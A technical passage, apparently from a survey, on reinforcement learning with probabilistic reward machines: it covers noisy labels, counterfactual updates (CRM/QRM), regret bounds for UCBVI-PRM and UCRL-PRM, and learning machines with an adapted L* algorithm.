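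The simpler methods sometimes failed dangerously. In Traffic Light, the agent with thresholding often reversed through the intersection, where it could not see the light. A red light was never the most likely label there, so the agent's estimate of the machine state showed no violation. In Kitchen, the agent with independent updating often stayed in the entrance hall. In the 2022 version of this task, each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already. After ten steps outside the kitchen, independent updating gives a probability of $1 - (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.98$ that the dishes are clean, although the correct probability is still 1/3.

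The state predictor works for only one machine, so a designer who changes the task needs new training data with the correct machine states. The predictor may also be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur in the data. A label model can work with any machine that uses the same propositions, and it may not need special training. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o labeled images nearly as well as the purpose-built model did.

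### Newer work on uncertain labels

Parac and colleagues start from the sensor. Suppose that a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none, and that 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is only

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65$$

because the many empty cells together produce about one false alarm for every two true detections. An agent that steps left from (4,6) and gets a detection therefore believes with probability 0.65 that it has coffee and 0.35 that it does not.

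Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine itself from such uncertain labels, and the agent's policy takes the position and the belief as inputs. Prob-IRM uses independent updating, so it has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. At each step when the sensor does not fire, the probability of coffee is still about 0.0002. If the agent stands in an empty corridor for a full 500-step episode and the sensor never fires, these probabilities add up to a belief of about 9% that the agent has picked up coffee.

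This leak affected one of the experiments, in which the sensors for coffee, the office and decorations were all noisy. Some belief moved to the "delivered" state at every step, and an episode ended early once at least half of the belief was on final states. Agents with the correct hand-written machine did worse than agents with a learned one, which happened to leak more slowly.

The main tests added noise only to the first sensor the task required, at confidence levels (the probability that a detection is correct) of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. When two of 108 cells contain coffee, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time, so the noise is milder than a 20% error rate. Prob-IRM performed as well as agents that had the correct machine on the coffee task and on a task that adds mail. It also learned to visit four locations in order, except at 0.8, where one difficult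 set of maps lowered the average. A method that ignored the noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

A more realistic test replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agents with the correct machine learned to perform optimally. One likely reason is that a trained classifier makes the same mistake each time it receives the same input, and independent updating counts each repeat as new evidence.

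*RM-VLM* (2026) takes its labels from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and adds two kinds of information to the belief update. One is how often the model detects each proposition when it is true and when it is false. The other is a prior $p(\ell \mid y)$ over the true labels, which depends on the machine state and can rule out combinations that never occur together, such as being at the office and on a decoration. With these ingredients, a predicted label $\hat\ell$ has a matrix with the entries

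$$\mathbf{T}_{\hat\ell}(y,y') = \sum_{\ell \,:\, \tau(y,\ell) = y'} p(\ell \mid y)\,\Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell)$$

and the agent multiplies its belief by this matrix and rescales it, just as it does with $\mathbf{H}(\ell,r)$. The predicted label now serves as evidence about the state, as the reward did before. An update of this form still assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it does not solve the problem of repeated mistakes.

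*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes a reward machine that takes probabilities as input. The designer writes the task in signal temporal logic, a language for timed requirements on measured quantities. For example, a proposition might be that a robot is within distance 1 of a target at position 4. The machine receives a probability for this proposition rather than a yes or no, and the probability depends on how far inside the region the robot is. In the paper's worked example, the probability is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.6 at position 3.1, and 1 once the robot is at least half a unit inside.

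The machine's memory is a distribution over the states of an underlying automaton, and its reward is proportional to the share of probability on the accepting states. At position 3.1, for instance, 0.6 of the probability stays in the state for "inside the region". The other 0.4 counts as having left, and half of it starts a timer for returning within one time unit. The robot sees this whole distribution, so the rewards are Markovian.

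This machine also treats each step as an independent draw, so the probability of being in an accepting state keeps falling while the robot stays on the boundary. The same kind of compounding gave the mining robot a false belief. Here the designer adds the uncertainty on purpose, and the falling probability encourages the robot to stay well inside the region.

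## Learning a policy when the machine is given

If a designer has written the machine and the agent can see its state, the agent can use ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, keeping an estimate $Q(x,y,a)$ for each state pair $(x,y)$ and action $a$. This works unchanged for probabilistic machines because the agent does not need to know $P$, $\tau$ or $\varrho$.

The drawback is that each step changes only one estimate. An agent that walks into the office without coffee learns that this walk earns nothing, but it has to discover separately that the same walk would have earned a reward of 1 with good coffee.

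### One step, every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues removed this waste with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) in 2018 and a successor, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), in 2020. Both methods rely on $P$ being independent of the machine state, which makes a move from $x$ to $x'$ an equally good sample of the environment whether or not the agent has coffee.

For a deterministic machine, CRM handles a step as follows:

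1. The agent takes action $a$ in $x$, arrives in $x'$ and computes the label $\ell = L(x,a,x')$.
2. For every machine state $\bar y$, not just the current one, it looks up the next state $\tau(\bar y,\ell)$ and the reward $\varrho(\bar y,\ell)$.
3. It updates the estimate for each $\bar y$ as if the machine had been in that state:

$$Q(x,\bar y,a) \leftarrow Q(x,\bar y,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\varrho(\bar y,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',\tau(\bar y,\ell),a') - Q(x,\bar y,a)\bigr]$$

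Take the three-cell coffee task, with all estimates at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent starts in the corridor without coffee, moves right and reaches the office. The label is $\{o\}$, and this one step gives three updates:

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | New estimate for moving right in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *none* (the actual state) | *none* | 0 | 0 |
| *good* | *finished* | 1 | 0.1 |
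| *weak* | *finished* | 0 | 0 |

The agent has never held coffee, but it has already begun to learn where to take it.

QRM keeps a separate value function for each machine state, while CRM keeps a single one that takes the machine state as an input. The two make identical updates when the values are stored in a table, and differ only when neural networks replace the table.

### When the machine's next state is random

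With a probabilistic machine, step 2 no longer has a single result. For each $\bar y$, an agent that knows $\tau$ can draw a next state $\bar y'$ from $\tau(\bar y,\ell,\cdot)$ and use the reward $\varrho(\bar y,\ell,\bar y')$. Each synthetic step has the same probability as in the product MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with a table of values converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Their proof requires only that synthetic steps have the right probabilities, so it also applies to probabilistic machines.

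The agent can also skip the draw and average over the possible next states:

$$Q(x,\bar y,a) \leftarrow Q(x,\bar y,a) + \alpha\Bigl[\sum_{\bar y'} \tau(\bar y,\ell,\bar y')\bigl(\varrho(\bar y,\ell,\bar y') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',\bar y',a')\bigr) - Q(x,\bar y,a)\Bigr]$$

Averaging gives the same expected target as drawing, with less noise. Suppose that the later values in the three-cell task are already correct and the agent reaches the coffee machine. For the state *none*, drawing gives a target of 0.771 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while averaging always gives 0.694.

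Neither version works if the agent does not know $\tau$. It then sees only one draw, for the state the machine was in, and cannot tell what the machine would have done in its other states. It would first have to estimate $\tau$ from earlier draws.

Corazza and colleagues ran QRM on probabilistic machines, including the one for their coffee-or-soda task. Over 20 runs on that task and on a second task with two doors, QRM converged to the optimal policy. They used QRM as the baseline for a method that prunes the machine using causal knowledge. They did not compare it with Q-learning on the product, so their results do not show how much the shared updates help when the machine is probabilistic.

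### Experiments with deterministic machines

The main evidence for CRM comes from experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, all on deterministic machines. The baseline was standard learning on the product, so it also saw the machine state. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of sharing experience across machine states, not the benefit of having a machine. The comparison also included a hierarchical method, HRM, which learns a separate policy for each edge of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses which edge to aim for.

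In the office gridworld, agents alternated between four tasks over 60 runs. CRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four and far outperformed Q-learning on the product. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because a policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another is better placed for the delivery. On the single task of delivering both coffee and mail, CRM's lead was smaller. Its lead was much larger in a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron to make a bridge. Rewards there are rarer, and Q-learning on the product made little progress.

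The other two environments have continuous states and need neural networks. In the first, the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. All the agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from a stored collection of past steps. CRM added its synthetic steps to this collection. CRM did best, though it trained on batches $|Y|$ times as large. QRM did about as well with a small network for each machine state, whereas CRM needed one large network.

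The second environment is a simulated running robot with six joints. When the task was to run back and forth between two points, CRM averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps and HRM about 6. The baseline did no better than random even after 30 million training steps. CRM did worse on a task designed to be hard for it, in which the robot had to pass a series of points on the way to a distant goal, because imagining another machine state rarely yields a reward in that task. HRM reached the goal in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took about 120 in some runs.

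These comparisons use environment steps as the measure, which leaves out computation. At every step, CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM makes one per edge.

### Sharing experience is not exploration

CRM lets the agent learn more from each step, but it does not help the agent decide where to go next. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, tested QRM in a 15-by-15-cell maze with two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the nearer machine earns a reward of 1, and delivering it from the other earns 1,000. QRM kept delivering the nearby coffee and took 9.9 million steps on average, over ten runs, to match the optimal policy.

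Their own algorithm, QR-Max, needed about 20,000 steps. It estimates $P$ by counting and treats any action it has tried fewer than 39 times in a cell as if it led to the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks out those actions. R-Max, an older algorithm that explores in the same way but treats every pair $(x,y)$ as a separate state, needed 82,000 steps. QR-Max keeps one count for each cell and action, whatever the machine state, and a separate count for the machine's transitions. A version of QR-Max that was given $\tau$, and so could add counterfactual updates, needed only 5,630 steps.

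QR-Max assumes that the reward machine is deterministic, so it records each transition after one observation. With a probabilistic coffee machine, it would record after one good cup that the coffee is always good. Trapasso and colleagues kept the required number of observations adjustable but left probabilistic machines for future work.

### UCBVI-PRM: exploring when the machine is known

Lin and Zhang designed UCBVI-PRM for probabilistic machines. The agent knows $\tau$ and $\varrho$, sees the machine state and has to learn $P$. It acts in episodes of $H$ steps, with no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. Its regret over $K$ episodes is the total value it loses by not following an optimal policy:

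$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(V^*_1(x_{k,1},y_{k,1}) - V^{\pi_k}_1(x_{k,1},y_{k,1})\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, $(x_{k,1},y_{k,1})$ is the pair where that episode starts, and the subscript on $V$ is the step within the episode. The name comes from UCBVI, "upper confidence bound value iteration", an algorithm for ordinary MDPs. Before each episode, UCBVI-PRM does the following:

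1. It counts $N(x,a)$, the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in $x$, and $N(x,a,x')$, the number of those times it arrived in $x'$. The estimate of $P$ is $\hat P(x,a,x') = N(x,a,x')/N(x,a)$. The counts combine data from all machine states.
2. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. The value of each action is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next pair, computed with $\hat P$ and the true $\tau$, plus a bonus for uncertainty. The value can never exceed $H$.
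3. The agent follows the policy with the highest values for one episode and adds the new steps to its data.

To size the bonus, the algorithm must judge how far off its values might be. It uses a function $W$, which gives the value the agent can expect once it knows where it has landed but before the machine has made its draw:

$$W_h(x,y,a,x') = \sum_{y'} \tau\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)\,V_h(x',y')$$

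Since $\tau$ is known, an error in the expected next value can come only from $\hat P$:

$$\sum_{x',y'} \bigl(\hat P - P\bigr)(x,a,x')\,\tau\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)\,V_{h+1}(x',y') = \sum_{x'} \bigl(\hat P - P\bigr)(x,a,x')\,W_{h+1}(x,y,a,x')$$

The machine's next state no longer appears on the right-hand side, which leaves an error in a distribution over $|X|$ cells instead of $|X||Y|$ pairs.

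The bonus has four terms:

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{8\iota\,\mathrm{Var}_{x' \sim \hat P}(W_{h+1})}{N(x,a)}} + \frac{14H\iota}{3N(x,a)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\iota}{N(x,a)}} + \sqrt{\frac{8\sum_{x'} \hat P(x,a,x')\,\min\Bigl(\frac{100^2H^3|X|^2|A|\iota^2}{N'_{h+1}(x')},\,H^2\Bigr)}{N(x,a)}}$$

Here $\iota = \ln(6|Y||X||A|T/\delta)$, $T = KH$ is the total number of steps, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. $N'_{h+1}(x')$ is the number of times the agent was in $x'$ at step $h+1$ of an episode. The first term is largest where the value depends heavily on which cell the agent lands in. The second covers the error from small sample sizes, the third covers the uncertain immediate reward, and the fourth accounts for $W$ being computed from estimated values.

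In the three-cell task, using $W$ reduces the variance and makes the first term of the bonus about six times smaller. When the agent moves left from the start, the value of the next pair is 0.857, 0 or 0.677, with probabilities 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2. The variance is about 0.054, mostly from the risk of weak coffee. The agent already knows the odds of this risk, so it has no reason to investigate it. $W$ averages over the risk and takes only two values, 0.771 at the coffee machine and 0.677 in the corridor, so its variance is about 0.0014.

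### Why the machine's size drops out of the bound

Lin and Zhang prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(K) \le 72\,\iota\sqrt{H|X||A|T} + 2500\,H^2|X|^2|A|^{3/2}\iota^2 + 4H\sqrt{T\iota}$$

The first term dominates once $T \ge H^3|X|^3|A|^2$, provided that $|X||A| \ge H$. The number of machine states appears only inside the logarithm $\iota$, so increasing it from 5 to 500 adds about 4.6 to $\iota$.

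A rough version of the argument shows why. The regret is at most about the sum of the bonuses that the agent meets along the way. For the main part of that sum, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_t \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(W)}{N_t}} \le \sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_t(W)}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{N_t}}$$

The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so the variances within one episode add up to at most about $H^2$. There are $T/H$ episodes, so the first sum is at most about $HT$. In the second sum, each counter $N(x,a)$ contributes $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, or about $\ln T$, and there are $|X||A|$ counters. Multiplying the square roots of the two sums gives $\sqrt{H|X||A|T}$ up to logarithms. An algorithm that treats the pairs as unrelated states has $|X||Y||A|$ counters, so its bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{|Y|}$.

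No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{H|X||A|T}$ in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Bourel and coauthors showed this in 2023 for deterministic machines, and it also applies to probabilistic machines because deterministic machines are a special case of them.

The guarantee describes how regret grows over very long runs. In a warehouse of 4 by 4 cells with 5 actions and 12 steps per episode, the first term becomes the larger one only after about 177 million steps, even ignoring the constants. With the constants, the second term alone exceeds $T$ until the robot has taken more than a trillion steps. Each step adds at most 1 to regret, so regret can never exceed $T$, and the bound is uninformative for any realistic run. Experiments therefore have to justify using UCBVI-PRM in practice.

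### RiverSwim and the warehouse

Lin and Zhang tested the algorithm on one task with a deterministic machine and one with a probabilistic machine, averaging 16 runs in each setting. They tuned how strongly each algorithm explores, choosing from the same number of options for each.

RiverSwim is a chain of positions in which swimming left always works and swimming right may fail. The agent earns its reward for visiting the two ends in sequence, which a deterministic machine tracks. UCBVI-PRM was compared with two algorithms for deterministic machines from the 2023 paper by Bourel and coauthors, on chains of 5, 10 and 15 positions with episodes of 10, 20 and 30 steps. It had no clear advantage on the shortest chain, but its lead grew on the longer ones. The other two algorithms optimise the long-run average reward, so they probably perform below their best in short episodes.

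The probabilistic task is the warehouse, where the robot has a 20% chance of having to wait for the item and a 10% chance of having to wait at the delivery point. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7, slips to each side with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.1. A fifth action, staying in place, always works, so the robot can wait.

| Warehouse | Steps per episode |
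|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 |
| 4 by 4 | 12 |
| 5 by 5 | 15 |

The only baseline was UCBVI on the product MDP. UCBVI-PRM had lower regret in all three warehouses, and its margin grew with grid size and episode length. UCBVI-PRM shared data across machine states and was given the 20% and 10% probabilities in advance, whereas UCBVI had to estimate every transition of the product MDP. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages. A comparison with CRM, which can use the same information, would also have been informative.

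### UCRL-PRM: learning the machine's probabilities

A designer may know the stages of a task but not the probabilities involved. Bourel and colleagues address this case with UCRL-PRM. The agent sees the machine state but knows neither $P$ nor $\tau$. It acts in one uninterrupted run, and its regret after $T$ steps is $Tg^* - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t$, where $g^*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain.

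Their laundry gridworld is a task of this kind. The agent has to learn that the washing machine works 95% of the time with the access card and 1% of the time without it. It can collect the card and the clothes in either order, but receives a penalty for running the washing machine without clothes. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and to each side with probability 0.15. The task restarts after each reward.

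UCRL-PRM keeps two sets of counts, $N(x,a)$ for the environment and $N(y,\ell)$ for the machine, and computes the estimates $\hat P$ and $\hat\tau$ from them. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable model consistent with the data. When the count for some $(x,a)$ or $(y,\ell)$ has doubled, it computes a new policy.

Finding the most favourable model is harder than in an ordinary MDP because the product's probabilities multiply two unknowns. Choosing the best $P$ and $\tau$ together is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. Bourel and colleagues avoid the problem by searching a larger set of models that is easier to handle. Labels in their setting depend only on $x$ and $a$, so for a given pair and action

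$$\sum_{x',y'} \bigl|P\,\tau - \hat P\,\hat\tau\bigr| \le \sum_{x'} \bigl|P - \hat P\bigr| + \sum_{y'} \bigl|\tau - \hat\tau\bigr|$$

The algorithm can therefore consider every distribution over next pairs whose distance from $\hat P\hat\tau$ is at most the sum of the two error margins. Some of these distributions do not correspond to any real environment and machine, which makes the agent a little too optimistic, but the set still contains the true model with high probability.

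One variant, UCRL-PRM-L1, bounds the total error of each distribution, as above. The other, UCRL-PRM-B, bounds the error of each probability separately, which helps when each action has few possible outcomes. The table compares their regret bounds, without logarithms and lower-order terms, with those of similar algorithms that ignore the structure of the product. $D$ is the diameter of the product MDP, and $E$ is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. $k_X$, $k_Y$ and $k$ are the largest numbers of possible next cells, machine states and pairs. The last column gives the factor that multiplies $D\sqrt{T}$ for 108 cells, 4 actions and a five-state machine, with $E = 3$, $k_X = 3$, $k_Y = 2$ and $k = 6$.

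| Algorithm | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 on the product | $D\,\lvert X\rvert\lvert Y\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert T}$ | 1,080 |
| UCRL-PRM-L1 | $D\sqrt{(\lvert X\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert + \lvert Y\rvert^2E)\,T}$ | 216 |
| UCRL2-B on the product | $D\sqrt{\lvert X\rvert\lvert Y\rvert\lvert A\rvert k\,T}$ | 114 |
| UCRL-PRM-B | $D\sqrt{(\lvert X\rvert\lvert A\rvert k_X + \lvert Y\rvert Ek_Y)\,T}$ | 36 |

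Learning the machine adds a separate term under the square root. In this example, that term is 30 for UCRL-PRM-B, compared with 1,296 for the environment. Not knowing $\tau$ therefore matters little when the machine is much smaller than the map and its state is visible.

### The diameter

The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one pair to another, for the two pairs where this number is largest. It appears in the bounds because an agent that acts on a wrong estimate may end up far from any reward, and $D$ limits how long it can take to get back. In a task that never restarts, the agent has to get back on its own. If it can never return to some pair, $D$ is infinite and the bounds give no guarantee.

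Random transitions in the reward machine can make the diameter $D$ large. If the only way to reach some machine state is to run the washing machine without the card, the agent needs 100 attempts on average to get there. $D$ is then at least 100, even if no sensible policy would try to reach that state.

For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues replace $D$ in the main term with a smaller quantity, the RM-restricted diameter. For a pair $(x,y)$, it counts only travel between machine states that could directly follow $y$ given the labels available in $x$. Suppose 20 machine states form a ring, each relevant label moves the machine one place around it, and such labels occur on about one step in ten. The ordinary diameter is about 101 steps, the time needed to get halfway round, but the restricted diameter is at most about 21. No one has proved a similar improvement for probabilistic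 machines.

They also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{D|X||A|T}$, again using deterministic machines, and suspect that the true limit for probabilistic ones is higher. The support for UCRL-PRM is theoretical. The main text uses the laundry task as an illustration and reports no experiments.

### What each method has to know

All these methods require the agent to see the machine state. They differ in what else the designer must supply.

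| Method | Known in advance | Estimated from experience | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the product | nothing further | values | discounted return |
| QRM and CRM | $\tau$, $\varrho$ and the labels | values | discounted return |
| QR-Max | that the machine is deterministic | $P$, $\tau$ and rewards | discounted return |
| UCBVI-PRM | $\tau$, $\varrho$ and the labels | $P$ | total reward per episode |
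| UCRL-PRM | the labels and the average reward for each $y$ and $\ell$ | $P$ and $\tau$ | long-run average reward |

Bourel and colleagues show that UCRL-PRM can also learn the average rewards, at the price of slightly more regret.

If the machine is a program that runs during training, the designer wrote its probabilities and can give them to the agent, so CRM and UCBVI-PRM are natural choices. If the machine's random transitions represent physical events, such as a lock that sometimes sticks, the probabilities are probably unknown and UCRL-PRM fits better. But the agent must still be able to observe whether the lock opened. Bourel and colleagues leave the case of a hidden machine state to future work.

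### Exploring before the task is known

Because $P$ does not depend on the task, an agent can study the environment first and receive its machine later. Lin and Zhang give a method for this, known as reward-free exploration. For each cell, the agent trains policies with a reward of 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, so it learns to reach every cell it can. It then collects data by following these policies at random and estimates $P$. When a task arrives, a planner computes a policy from the estimate.

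The method rests on a lemma about how much an error in $\hat P$ can distort the value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$, even if both the reward and the policy depend on the whole history:

$$\bigl|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\bigr| \le G \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{x,a,x'} \bigl|\hat P(x,a,x') - P(x,a,x')\bigr|\,\mu^\pi_h(x,a)$$

Here $\mu^\pi_h(x,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in $x$ at step $h$, and $G$ is the largest expected reward that any trajectory can earn. Errors matter only in places that the policy visits.

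The agent needs on the order of $|X|^5|A|^3H^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms, to come within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for every possible reward. The original method for Markovian rewards needs $|X|^2|A|H^5/\varepsilon^2$. General history-dependent rewards also require a planner that can handle them, and that planner may only be approximate. With a probabilistic reward machine, value iteration on the product solves the planning problem exactly. One round of exploration could then serve any number of machines on the same map, provided that their propositions describe events in the recorded steps. Lin and Zhang did not test the method in experiments.

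### Deep reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work with neural networks trains one agent for many machines. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy on randomly generated machines and floor plans, with tasks such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A graph neural network, which takes nodes and edges as input, turns each machine state into a list of numbers. The policy combines the numbers for the current machine state with the agent's view of the nearby cells.

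Most random combinations of task and floor plan are impossible because the required object is missing or out of reach. Agents trained only on random combinations solved almost none of the test problems. ATLAS favours combinations on which the agent still falls short of the best return seen so far, and agents trained this way did far better. ATLAS uses PPO, which learns only from steps the current policy has just taken, so it cannot use CRM's synthetic steps. The generator keeps every machine deterministic. When it puts a proposition on one edge, it adds the negation to all the other edges that leave the same state.

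Other studies share experience across similar states or clock readings. Trapasso and colleagues adapted QR-Max to continuous states by grouping similar states together. The adapted version came close to optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a DQN with the same inputs needed more than 500. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines for tasks with time limits, and generates synthetic steps for other clock readings. On two standard gridworlds, this raised returns and helped agents finish sooner.

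None of the recent deep-learning studies covered here trains a network on a machine with random transitions. ATLAS, the work on noisy labels by Parac and colleagues, *RM-VLM*, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) all use deterministic machines. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to make machines more expressive, but also keeps their transitions deterministic. Kazemi and colleagues allow random transitions in their work on average reward.

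Nothing obvious prevents a DQN agent that knows $\tau$ from drawing a next machine state for each synthetic step before storing it, as a tabular agent would. None of these studies reports how well that works.

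## Learning the machine from observed rewards

UCRL-PRM can estimate a machine's probabilities because it observes the machine's states. When an agent observes only labels and rewards, and no one has specified the machine that connects them, it has to infer how many states the task has and how they connect. The main method for probabilistic machines adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata.

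### Angluin's L*

L* learns a deterministic automaton, which accepts some sequences of symbols and rejects others, by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the target automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the guess gets wrong.

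Suppose the unknown automaton accepts the label sequences that end with a coffee delivery. It accepts $\{c\}, \{o\}$ but not $\{o\}, \{c\}$. The learner cannot see the automaton's states, but it can infer that two histories lead to different states if some continuation is accepted after one but not the other. The continuation $\{o\}$ completes a delivery after $\{c\}$ but not at the start, so the automaton needs at least two states.

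The learner keeps a table with a set of histories $S$ as its rows and a set of continuations $E$ as its columns. Each cell holds the answer for one history followed by one continuation. Before it makes a guess, the learner checks two properties:

- The table is closed if every row, extended by one symbol, matches some existing row. If an extension matches none, it leads to a new state, and the learner adds it as a row.
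- The table is consistent if any two matching rows still match after the same extra symbol. If they don't, the learner adds a column that tells them apart.

Each group of matching rows then becomes a state of the guessed automaton. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes as rows and repeats the checks. Angluin proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the target automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

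### Counts in place of answers

With a probabilistic machine, the same labels can earn a reward of 1 on one run and 0 on the next, so a single answer is not enough. Dohmen and colleagues fill the table with reward counts, as Tappler and colleagues did in 2019 to learn MDPs. A history now lists rewards as well as labels, because the rewards can show which transition the machine took. Each continuation ends with a label. For a history $h$ that ends with a label, the table records $n(h,r)$, the number of times the next reward was $r$, and $n(h)$ is the total over all rewards.

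Suppose for now that the agent can produce any label at any step, as it could if the labels stood for buttons. In the coffee task, with enough data, the share of runs that end with a reward of 1 would be about:

| History so far | Then $\{o\}$ | Then $\{c\}$, reward 0, $\{o\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.9 |
| $\{c\}$, reward 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $\{d\}$, reward 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{c\}$, reward 0, $\{o\}$, reward 1 | 0 | 0 |

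If the table had only the first column, the starting history would look the same as one with a broken decoration. The consistency check extends both histories by $\{c\}$ with reward 0. A delivery then succeeds 90% of the time after the extended starting history but never after the one with the broken decoration, so the learner adds the second column.

### Testing whether two histories differ

Observed shares vary by chance, so the learner needs a rule for when two rows really differ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a share can stray from the true probability. If a reward has probability $p$ after some history, and $\hat p$ is its share in $n$ observations, then

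$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to a small number $\delta$ gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. If two histories have the same $p$ and both shares lie within their margins, the shares differ by at most the sum of the margins. Dohmen and colleagues therefore count $h$ and $h'$ as different if both have data and, for some reward $r$,

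$$\left|\frac{n(h,r)}{n(h)} - \frac{n(h',r)}{n(h')}\right| > \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(h)}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(h')}}\right)$$

Their paper prints these conditions as alternatives, which would make any two histories with data count as different. The earlier preprint by Velasquez and colleagues correctly requires all of them. Both papers suggest $\delta = 1/M^3$, where $M$ is the number of samples so far, so the test becomes stricter as data accumulates.

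For example, suppose that $M = 1{,}000$. The agent has gone to the office with coffee 100 times and earned a reward of 1 on 91 of them. It has gone without coffee 50 times and never earned anything. Then $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the first factor is $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln(2 \times 10^9)} \approx 3.27$, and the threshold is

$$3.27 \times (0.1 + 0.141) \approx 0.79$$

The shares differ by 0.91, so the two histories lead to different states. The test needs a lot of data to detect even a difference this large. With equal numbers of observations, the threshold stays above 1 until each history has 43, so no difference can pass the test before then.

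Smaller differences take far longer to detect. Suppose a building has two coffee machines, each with its own proposition, and one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%. At $M = 100{,}000$, the learner needs about 7,000 deliveries from each to detect this difference of 0.1.

### Building the hypothesis machine

Two histories are compatible if the test finds no difference in any column. Compatibility is not transitive, so it does not divide the histories into separate groups. At $M = 1{,}000$ with 100 observations each, the threshold is about 0.65, so a share of 0.5 is compatible with both 0 and 1, although 0 and 1 are not compatible with each other. Each history therefore takes as its representative the compatible history with the most data about its next step.

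The closedness check now requires every extension observed at least once to be compatible with some representative. For two compatible histories, the consistency check compares only their extensions by labels and rewards that have been observed after both.

Each state of the hypothesis machine is a pair, made up of a representative and the last reward. From the state with representative $h$, label $\ell$ leads to the representative of $h\ell r$ with reward $r$, and the probability is the observed share

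$$\frac{n(h\ell,r)}{n(h\ell)}$$

If $n(h\ell)$ is below a chosen minimum, the label leads to a failure state instead. Each state includes the last reward, so different rewards lead to different states and the learned machine is reward-deterministic.

In the table for the coffee task, the last two rows are compatible, which leaves three representatives: no coffee, carrying coffee and finished. "Finished" can occur with a last reward of 0 or 1, so the hypothesis has four states, not counting the failure state.

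### Letting an agent answer the queries

No teacher is available in reinforcement learning, so an agent has to answer the queries by acting. Dohmen and colleagues take their approach to membership queries from Xu and colleagues, who developed it for deterministic machines. For a query with $n$ labels, the algorithm builds a reward machine with $n+1$ states that gives a reward of 1 each time the next label in the query appears and stays in its current state on any other label. A Q-learning agent trains on the product of this machine and the environment, while the algorithm records the task's real rewards in the table.

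Contrary to what Dohmen and colleagues state, a convergent learner doesn't always find the policy most likely to produce the query, because the query machine tolerates extra labels. Suppose one route produces a two-label query exactly half the time and otherwise produces nothing, while another always produces both labels with an extra one in between. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first route has an expected return of $0.5 \times 1.9 = 0.95$ and the second $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, so the agent learns the second route, which never produces the exact query.

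To answer an equivalence query, the algorithm runs the hypothesis machine alongside the environment and trains an agent on the real rewards. A counterexample is any sequence of labels and rewards that has probability 0 under the hypothesis or leads to its failure state. If a fixed number of episodes produces no counterexample, the algorithm stops.

This rule can stop the algorithm too early. If the hypothesis merges the two coffee machines, which have different failure rates, every run still has positive probability, so no run is a counterexample. Only the Hoeffding test can separate them, and the algorithm may stop long before it has thousands of deliveries from each.

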